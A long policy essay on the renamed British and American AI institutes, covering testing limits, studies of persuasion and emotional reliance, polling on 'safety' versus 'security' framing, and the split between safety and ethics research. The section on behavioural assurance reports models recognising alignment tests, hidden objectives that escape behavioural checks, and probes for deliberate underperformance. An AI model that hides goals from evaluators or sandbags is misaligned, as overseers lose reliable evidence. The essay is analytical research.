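Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, are more pessimistic about the renamings. They list the British institute's new name, the American institute's replacement and the international summits' change of title from "Safety" in 2023 to "Impact" in 2026. They accept that each change had its own cause, but argue that all of them moved away from verifying catastrophic risk before models are deployed.

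This is a fair description of public language, but it is misleading about what the British institute did. They partly concede this when they write that AISI and other testers expanded their voluntary access to models before release. The evidence for an institutional retreat consists mostly of names and remits, and the 2025 and 2026 output suggests the opposite, at least in Britain.

Their main argument is about method, and it is much stronger. Most tests are behavioural, meaning the tester gives a model tasks and records what it does. This works well for showing that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

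Seth and Sankarapu turn this into a measure they call the audit gap. They rank access to a model on a scale that rises from its behaviour, to its documentation, to partial and then full access to its internal workings, and finally to testers embedded by the state. A law or policy has a gap if its safety claims assume more access than independent testers have. They give their worst rating to California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, because it calls for claims about catastrophic risk that outside testers can't currently verify.

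AISI's recent results make this worry more pressing. AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't.

But the old institute had the same problem, so the argument doesn't show that the renaming made things worse. AISI has since moved towards the internal evidence that Seth and Sankarapu want. In July 2025 it explained why it was working on "white box" methods, which look inside the model. It has also tested probes, small classifiers trained to recognise signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's internal activity. They worked well on small models, but their accuracy dropped on a larger model with a more complex task. The retreat did not extend to this research, which is promising but not yet good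 enough.

Their criticism applies more strongly to the American order, which they don't discuss. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't check it under comparable conditions. The NSA decides whether a model is covered by using a classified benchmark and a threshold that it doesn't have to reveal, so even a correct decision would be fragile by their definition. Liu's proposal for independent assessors would solve only part of the problem, because the assessors would be checking the same secret test, which covers only one danger.

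## Which effects on society are still watched

British and American tests for weapons, hacking and escape risks examine one AI system at a time. Structural risk is hard to catch this way because it can build up while every system does exactly what its users ask. In 2025, critics of the new British remit feared that a security body would ignore harm without an attacker. That fear proved about half right in Britain and closer to the truth in the United States, though the American institute had less work on such harm to give up.

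### Why a government listens to people it needs

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system rebelling. Governments need workers to pay taxes, police and soldiers to follow orders, and officials to run things. This need has given governments a reason to educate people and extend their political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think that this need may do more than elections to keep states responsive, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

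The closest thing to an exception is the rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Its rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and they have less reason to care what everyone else thinks.

In a scenario where AI does most of the work, companies replace staff because their competitors do, wages shrink, and the state comes to rely on taxing AI profits. The state also automates much of its police and army, which removes people who could have refused an order. Elections may continue, but the government has less to lose by ignoring voters. Supporting people who have lost their jobs eases the economic problem but worsens the political one, because they come to depend on the government for their income.

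None of this requires a model to misbehave. A tester could give a tax-auditing model a thousand returns and find that it audits every one correctly. But the test would not measure how many people such models have replaced or where the state now gets its money, and the danger lies in those changes.

There may also be no incident to alert governments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as caused by many agents, with no single defining event, and places much of the remedy "downstream", in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met. Somebody has to keep measuring a slow loss of influence because, unlike a cyberattack, it doesn't get a government's attention by itself.

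The argument is a disputed forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well so far. The comparison with oil states seems weaker than the rest of the argument.

Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it needs Norwegians to staff its police and ministries. AI could remove that need as well.

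Safety advocates have a stake in this because Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could be permanent and might end in human extinction. They propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much popular culture people still create. They also want tests of how well frontier models write persuasive prose and influence people emotionally. A model-testing institute is well placed to run those tests, and the British one has done so.

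### Arguing with nearly 77,000 people

AISI's persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in December 2025, almost ten months after the institute was renamed. Across three experiments, 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

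One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 percentage points. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained among its participants. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI.

Larger models and arguments tailored to each listener made little difference, though many people had expected the danger to come from one or the other. Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

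Training a model specifically to persuade could do more. In one method, a second model predicted how much each of at least a dozen possible replies would change the listener's mind, and the system sent the most promising one. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so a government can't control AI persuasion just by watching a few big companies.

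Models persuaded best when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* cautions that this doesn't mean false claims work better than true ones. A model that makes 25 claims in one conversation may run out of accurate ones. AISI also doubts how far the results apply outside an experiment, because the participants were crowd-workers paid a fixed fee and nobody knows how many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

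In a separate survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, said they had used chatbots to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In trials, AISI found that chatbots and internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount, though it noted that other studies had reached different conclusions.

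An institute that had promised to stay away from freedom of speech went on to publish research on misinformation. The research was consistent with that promise, because researchers can measure how a chatbot affects voters' beliefs without deciding what anyone may say, but it shows that the exclusion covered little in practice.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

AISI researchers also ran trials on emotional reliance. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of an open model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. They varied its strength, like the dose in a drug trial, by multiplying the pattern by a larger or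 smaller number. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People with warm versions also reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sign of attachment grew over the month even as they felt less understood. Four weeks of conversation did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen presented the results as a warning about training models on people's short-term preferences.

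The effects were modest. The warm versions raised sadness at parting by about 6 points. Most of the increase over time came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may reflect the end of the study.

The commercial incentive is more worrying than the size of the effect. Developers often train models on what people like in short conversations, and this trial suggests that such ratings overstate how much people will like a warm model later. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and Kirk and colleagues found that models released between 2023 and 2025 had been getting warmer. This can continue without anyone intending harm, which makes it a small example of structural risk measured by an institute with "security" in its name.

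A third of the participants in the main trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these users had turned to general-purpose chatbots, and only 5% used products designed for companionship. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that emotional support often begins by accident, while someone is using a chatbot for a task. Good experiences then make people more likely to choose AI over other people next time. If so, rules for companion apps will miss most of the problem, and it makes sense to study the general-purpose models that the institute already tests.

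But Shi and colleagues work at universities, and the British trial used a model that anyone can download, so neither study needed secret access. If the institute dropped this research, others could continue it, provided that someone paid for the large trials.

### Overreliance, markets and the jobs question

The chapter on society in AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report also covers critical infrastructure. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services and sorted them by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents take actions such as transferring assets, as well as read and analyse data. The analysis doesn't cover how much anyone used the tools, but it is a start on the kind of measure Kulveit and colleagues want, which would track how many decisions people hand over to AI.

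AISI has set up a Societal Resilience Team to monitor how people use frontier AI. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* gives the team's four priorities:

- Overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as running energy grids.
- Emotional dependence.
- Fraud and other crime.
- Instability in financial markets as AI agents interact.

Only fraud and crime require someone who means harm. The market example is close to a textbook case of structural risk, because the market could crash even if every trading agent worked as intended. The prediction that a security remit would leave no room for such work was therefore wrong, at least formally. AISI's website defines the institute's job as evaluating risks to "national security and public safety", which leaves room for this work because "public safety" can cover a great deal.

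Effects on jobs get much less attention. The team is "interested in monitoring" the labour market but does not include it among the four priorities. The Trends Report also sets aside "more diffuse economic or environmental effects" in favour of effects closely tied to what models can do. Those diffuse economic effects drive the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The team chooses serious harms that it can feasibly track and reduce. This is sensible for a small team, but it favours harms that show up quickly. An institute with "safety" in its name might have used the same criteria.

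### Three subjects to delete

The clearest American order to drop social effects came in July 2025, when the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, rather than a testing programme.

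Thirteen months later NIST still had the 2023 text on its website, under a notice that a revised version was in progress. In July 2026 it still included advice that organisations prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". Officials may have resisted the change, had more urgent work, or found the revision difficult. A company that consulted the framework in the summer of 2026 got much the same advice as before, along with notice that the White House wanted some of it removed.

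The order was also narrower than it sounds. It did not list bias, although the framework includes "fair with their harmful biases managed" in its description of trustworthy AI systems. An editor who followed the order literally could also keep the framework's account of structural risk, which says that risks can be systemic or can arise from how people use a system and how it interacts with other systems.

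The center's own work matters more than a framework, which doesn't measure anything. In November 2026 the center asked for comments on a draft about evaluating uplift, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's new abbreviation for AI, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, which the British virus-protocol study measured. Researchers could use the same design to study persuasion or changes at work, but neither Lutnick's instructions nor the named subjects of the center's testing taskforce include those effects.

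Other American agencies have their own reasons to examine AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and its examiners have a framework for assessing how banks use AI, including in credit decisions (OCC, 2026). The framework's contents list has headings for compliance, testing and privacy but none for discrimination. Examiners may cover discrimination under compliance, since lenders must obey anti-discrimination law, but they would be checking the bank, not the underlying model.

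### Who measures what

| Effect | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Other bodies, in part: government programmes support remedies | Other bodies, in part: bank examiners review AI in credit decisions |
| Persuasion | The institute, in large experiments | No public body is known to run comparable experiments |
| Emotional reliance | The institute, in surveys and trials | No public body is known to run comparable trials |
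| Job loss | Other bodies count jobs; the institute lists the labour market as an interest | Other bodies count jobs; it is not among the center's stated subjects |
| Concentration of power | Competition regulators cover market power; nobody is known to measure the wider loss of human influence | The same |

The entries on jobs make both governments' monitoring look better than it is. Statistics offices can report that employment fell, but they have a much harder time telling how many of the lost jobs went to AI. The entries on power overstate the monitoring even more, because a competition regulator checks whether one company dominates a market, and ten companies competing to replace human officials could pass that test.

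International reviews fill some of the gaps, though they depend on measurements made by others. The second International AI Safety Report covers jobs and mental health as well as cyber-security, according to Mugglehead's *Global AI safety review flags deepfakes, job risks, and growing emotional reliance*.

### Did anyone take over bias?

The British government said that other teams would deal with bias, but its evidence was weak. In the letter to Onwurah, sent ten days after he announced the institute's new name, Kyle wrote that the matter was "being addressed" through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. These programmes were already under way, so he was not describing a transfer of the institute's work to a new team.

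Both could help a hospital or an employer that wants a fairer tool, but Kyle did not say that either would measure whether this year's frontier models are more biased than last year's.

A regular public measure of bias would settle the question. AISI has one for cyber tasks, but Kyle pointed to no similar series for bias. The programmes may have published valuable work on particular tools, so it would be unfair to say that the government abandoned work on bias. Still, his letter does not show that anyone took over the testing that the institute had promised in 2023.

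### How much was there to lose?

Defenders of the renaming can reply that the institutes hardly measured structural risk before 2025, which is largely correct for Britain. The British institute's founding paper listed diffuse social effects only as a possible research project. In September 2024 AISI published a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like, but its large studies of persuasion and emotional reliance came out after the renaming. The public now has more evidence about AI's effects on society than it had from the institute before the renaming.

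The new remit doesn't deserve much credit for this research. The first persuasion experiment used models from 2024, so the work probably began under the old name and continued after the change. The US institute's best-known tests already concerned national security, so it too had little measurement of structural risk to lose.

The loss is larger when measured against the third baseline, a broad institute that kept its money and its access to models. Such an institute could have tested each new model for bias before release, as the British government once promised. It could also have combined its knowledge of models' capabilities with government records of jobs, wages and taxes to warn ministers early if the state was coming to depend less on its citizens' work.

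Some of the necessary figures are available without an AI institute. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of the American economy stayed near 60% for over a century, and statisticians could see a steep fall without testing AI models. They would find it harder to tell whether AI had caused the fall, or which decisions people had stopped making. An institute with technical staff could help with both.

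Work on the decline of human influence over the state might not have got far. Nobody has a settled way to measure that influence, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop its decline. But limits on AI would cost companies and governments money, and few ministers will accept that on the basis of a forecast. They would first need figures showing the decline, and neither institute has the job of producing them.

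## Surveys and experiments on how AI risk is framed

Critics have long complained that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and deepfake pornography. If they are right, a British institute that studies loss of control but ignores bias both leaves bias unmeasured and, through its warnings, makes the public care less about it. The survival argument assumes that the word "security" wins support that "safety" can't. Researchers have directly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people, but there is less evidence on whether "security" wins more support.

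### Extinction headlines and everyday harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

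One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how sensational they were.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The February study asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised this might mix up probability and severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

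The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If such headlines distract people from immediate harms, they should also have lowered the ratings of those harms. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Significant after correction? |
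|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, a few would probably look significant by chance.

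Only one of the seven estimates points towards distraction. In the May study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, perhaps because losing a job seems minor compared with extinction. The larger June study didn't reproduce this. But it surveyed only Americans, while half of the May participants were British, so it doesn't quite rule out an effect in Britain.

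This is good evidence that safety advocates' warnings about catastrophe don't make the public indifferent to bias, but much weaker evidence about the effects of government remits. Readers can become more afraid of rogue AI without becoming less afraid of discrimination, but an institute that assigns a researcher to one subject has one fewer for the others. The headlines also didn't address bias, whereas the British government announced that its institute would not work on it. And a remit lasts for years, during which it affects what findings journalists have to report.

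*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

### Does "security" bring the parties together?

Hoes and Gilardi compared headlines about extinction with headlines about present harms, and none used the security framing that the governments adopted. The closest experiment on security framing was not about AI. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* tested whether a message about the threat from China would make Democrats and Republicans less hostile to each other. None of its four measures of hostility fell by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also interpreted their results as challenging the common view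 that foreign threats drive the parties further apart.

The result doesn't refute the survival argument, because people who dislike each other can still agree on a testing budget. But it is discouraging for anyone who hoped that naming an enemy would unite the parties.

In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, reported an older experiment on messages about an AI arms race. It concluded that communicating the dangers of such a race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". An institute's name is too short to explain those trade-offs.

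The most direct evidence on wording comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), for which the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that polls American voters, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Of eight differently worded questions about federal oversight, the one about national security testing got the least support, at 59%.

One question in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) described almost exactly what the US center does. In it, government experts test advanced models before release, focusing on cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and other dangerous uses. The next question described a formal safety review before release and compared AI to other products that could affect public safety. Both questions included one argument for and one against.

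| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security testing | 56% | 65% | 56% |
| Formal safety review | 64% | 66% | 65% |

Republicans supported the two proposals about equally, while Democrats' support was 8 points lower for the security version. The security wording therefore seems to have lost some Democratic support without attracting more Republicans, the voters it was supposed to win over.

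This wasn't an experiment. The same people answered both questions, and the arguments against the proposals differed. Critics of the security tests warned of government influence over private companies, while critics of the safety review warned of red tape. The security question also ended by asking whether people supported "government safety testing", so both questions used the word "safety". The sample included about 340 Republicans, too few to detect a small advantage for either wording.

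A larger share of Republicans than Democrats supported some security measures, namely export controls (72% to 61%) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%). But 72% of both Republicans and Democrats supported mandatory safety tests before release, so Republicans who favor security measures don't necessarily oppose safety measures.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Nobody appears to have tested whether renaming a government institute changes support for it. The effect of the new names can't be separated out in the real cases, because Kyle and Lutnick changed the institutes' remits at the same time and public opinion about AI was changing anyway.

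An experiment could test whether Republicans react to an AI testing body's name or to its work on bias. Every participant would read about a body with the same staff and powers. The descriptions would randomly vary whether its name contains "safety", "security" or "standards", whether it tests for bias, and whether it studies loss of control. With 4,800 participants, as many as in the largest study by Hoes and Gilardi, each of the twelve versions would have 400 readers and each name 1,600.

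Such an experiment would also have to ask about more than approval. Participants could choose between a budget of $10 million and one of $100 million for the body. After reading that it had found a dangerous model, they could say whether they believed the finding and would support an expensive rule in response. Leicht's objection to relabelling concerns this last step, where a pleasant name may no longer help. The most useful participants would be legislators' staff, who would also be the hardest to recruit.

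In a related experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests whether people give more support to regulatory proposals that strengthen people's safety than to ones that strengthen technological innovation, and whether they prefer proposals from governments to those from private firms. The researchers predicted that left-leaning people would favour government regulation more strongly than right-leaning people. Their main hypotheses compare safety with innovation, not with security, so the experiment can't settle whether "security" wins more support than "safety".

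### What voters wanted before the names changed

Polls from before 2025 help separate the effect of the new names from what voters already thought. In June 2024, when the US institute still had "safety" in its name, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans told the AI Policy Institute that they preferred a "careful controlled approach" to AI, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. The alternative was to move quickly and build the most powerful systems. The careful option included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so some people may have chosen it for security reasons even before the institute was renamed.

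Later polls had similar results. In December 2025, a Fox News poll found that eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully, while two in ten preferred developing it quickly to stay ahead of countries like China.

The strongest figures come from September 2026, after a summer of alarming incidents. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. It also found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival.

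AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 2,140 adults conducted the same month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten people in that poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

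Competing for AI leadership is popular when pollsters ask about it alone. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race for dominance. But when Change Research made voters choose in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents.

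### Where the parties differ

The apparent gap between the parties depends heavily on the survey question. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no difference between them when it asked whether AI was at least somewhat risky for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a large difference when it asked whether the risks were very serious. Fox News (2026) found the parties close together on putting the public interest first but far apart on working with other countries.

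| View | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | AP-NORC |
| Regulatory guardrails are better than no regulation | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute |
| Protecting the public interest should come first | 83% | 77% | Fox News |
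| The US should coordinate with other countries on AI | about 60% | about 40% | Fox News |

Most Democrats and Republicans think AI is risky and want rules for it. Democrats are more alarmed and more willing to work with foreign governments. The difference over working with foreign governments may be the most troubling for safety advocates, because giving the institutes a security remit is unlikely to make Republican voters more supportive of international agreements.

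The gap in concern between liberals and conservatives is also new. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Conservatives' concern barely changed in the years when a Republican administration replaced "safety" with "security". The rise among liberals may be because they distrust Trump as well as the technology.

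If fear of AI comes to mark a person as liberal, Republican politicians may grow suspicious of it, whatever it is called.

### What people fear from AI

In Britain, both Kyle and Birtwistle said that the public agreed with them about the exclusion of bias. There is some support for each claim. Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose people while 33% chose agents. A remit covering criminals, hackers and hostile states fits the majority's concern.

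But Quinnipiac didn't offer bias as an option. Hoes and Gilardi asked about immediate harms, and their participants, including the British ones, ranked ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses among the most pressing risks. They thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but expected both to have about the same impact. They answered in early 2024, when fewer people had heard of AI agents escaping their makers' control, but their answers favour Birtwistle's view.

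Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy or communications organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to picture exponential growth. They say that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more effectively.

This is awkward for safety advocates in the United States, where the center studies none of those three subjects. The British institute at least measures emotional reliance, so its findings could interest people who would ignore a warning about loss of control.

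### Why legislators can ignore a majority

If most Republican voters already wanted safety rules in 2024, the institutes didn't need a security label to win over the public. But they could still have needed it to keep the support of officials, who write budgets and can close an institute without asking voters.

Officials have so far had little to fear from voters over AI risk. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A senator who opposes a safety rule therefore disagrees with many constituents but may not lose many of their votes. Voters who care also have no obvious party to support, since 39% in an AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

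Republican politicians can differ widely from their voters on AI regulation. Only 20% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted to stop states from regulating AI, yet Senator Ted Cruz tried to block many state AI laws in 2025.

Surveys of officials are older and smaller than the polls of voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected fairly similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what the government should do. Republicans were less supportive of policies on unemployment, safety and fairness. This weakens the survival argument, because dropping fairness would have removed only one of the things they disliked. But Republican support for regulation was rising, and by 2023, well before either institute changed its name, a majority of Republican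 local policymakers favoured it.

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They received responses from 129 offices in 44 states, or about 2%. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in it, so the study's case histories of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois are probably more informative than the survey percentages.

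In those years, both parties could support AI laws because neither had claimed the subject. Jacobson and colleagues describe "subsystem shopping", in which supporters of a policy attach it to whichever area of government is politically most favourable. A bill about AI could be a civil rights bill or an insurance bill, and the choice affected who opposed it. The security reframing looks like another case, since it moves AI safety from arguments over bias and speech to national defence, which both parties are used to funding. Subsystem shopping is probably the best theoretical support for the idea that a new label can help with legislators even if voters don't care.

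The same study also suggests a limit, since agreement broke down as lobbying became better organised and stronger measures replaced mild ones. A security label might protect voluntary testing, which is a mild measure. But binding rules for developers would bring back the old disagreement, and renaming the testing body probably wouldn't prevent that.

The label could even make such rules harder to pass. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because every rule then seems to help China. Voters mostly rejected this argument in the Change Research and Fox News polls, but that won't make much difference to Congress unless they care more about AI at elections. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political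 issue. If it does, legislators will have a reason to support safety rules whatever the testing body is called.

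## Whether safety advocates and AI ethics groups moved apart

Organised groups matter a lot if legislators can ignore a worried majority, because they turn worry into letters, advertisements and lawsuits. According to the coalition argument, safety advocates should have lost allies among these groups, because the renamings gave ethics groups less reason to support them. Research papers show that the safety and ethics fields were already working largely apart years before either institute changed its name. In American politics, safety advocates ran joint campaigns with a wide range of partners after the renamings, though these partners did not defend the institutes.

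### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from a set of 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of the 6,442, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both fields.

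They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked people who had written together. Of the links, 83.1% joined two people in the same field, compared with about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. The share was 73.5% among links involving safety researchers and 68.2% among those involving ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a link between the fields counts against each field's share but only once in the total.

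The real division may be smaller. The three percentages are exactly consistent with a calculation that used only two groups, but the study classified 51% of authors in the network as having worked with the vocabulary of both fields. If the calculation excluded these authors, it excluded the people most likely to connect the two sides.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, and concluded that contact depends on a handful of people. But when they assigned the field labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, which would be true even without a dispute over AI. A better measure shows a real but modest separation. Five steps through the network connected 16.9% of pairs from different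 fields, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

Most of these papers came out before February 2025, and researchers wrote many of the early 2025 ones in 2024. A division that old can't be an effect of the renaming. But the study pools all six years, so we can't use it to determine whether the gap was growing.

### Did the gap widen?

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of all accepted papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, the year of the renamings, but its share had grown fastest in 2024, when the number of safety papers went from 160 to 580.

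The two fields also differ in how often they discuss harm to people or social groups. About 11% of safety papers mentioned any such harm, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The safety figure hardly changed between 2020–22 (10.6%) and 2023–25 (11.3%), although the relative size of the two fields did. Few safety researchers had shown much interest in these harms before governments set up the institutes, so they didn't lose interest when the institutes were set up or renamed.

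Some of this contrast comes from definitions, since Silva and Oduro normally counted work on social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge this and offer a check that doesn't depend on that classification. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms, even though several found that safety measures such as toxicity filters had harmed speakers of African American English.

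Conference papers are also an imperfect record of what safety advocates do. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with scheming models, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the subjects that take up much of the British institute's time.

The paper is also evidence of how some ethics researchers see safety advocates. Silva and Oduro argue that safety researchers' neglect of anti-Black racism is no accident, and, like earlier critics, they trace the movement's ideas to eugenics. They quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, saying in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". The same year, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called machines that outsmart us a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Someone who finds such statements offensive was probably not a dependable ally of safety advocates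 in 2024, and restoring a line about bias to an institute's remit would not win them over.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) are more hopeful in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that much of the field resembles ordinary engineering. The most common worry was that a system would fail on noisy or unusual data. Undesirable behaviour, which includes an AI agent resisting correction, was the rarest of their eight types of risk. They think that tying "AI safety" to human extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may make people who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general.

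The search terms included "robust", so the results were bound to include many papers on noisy data. Still, many researchers evidently work on problems that matter to both safety advocates and AI ethics groups, and they don't have to join either side.

They finished their search on 1 November 2023, the day before the British institute opened, and already described the atmosphere as "divisive and sometimes unhealthy". By their account, the trouble began when the meaning of "safety" narrowed, well before any minister replaced the word with "security".

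The renaming may have removed an opportunity for the two fields to work together, though. Roytburg and Miller recommend shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist jailbreaks and treat social groups fairly at the same time. The British institute could have run such tests under its 2023 remit, with access that few universities have. But it had published so little on bias that the fields would have lost a largely unused opportunity, and their researchers can still build such tests without it.

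### The vote of 99 to 1

Campaign groups are a better test of the coalition argument than researchers, because legislators hear from them. The first big test after Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute was a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. House Republicans had put the ban into a budget bill, and Ted Cruz was promoting a version of it in the Senate. On 1 July 2025, four weeks after the renaming, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

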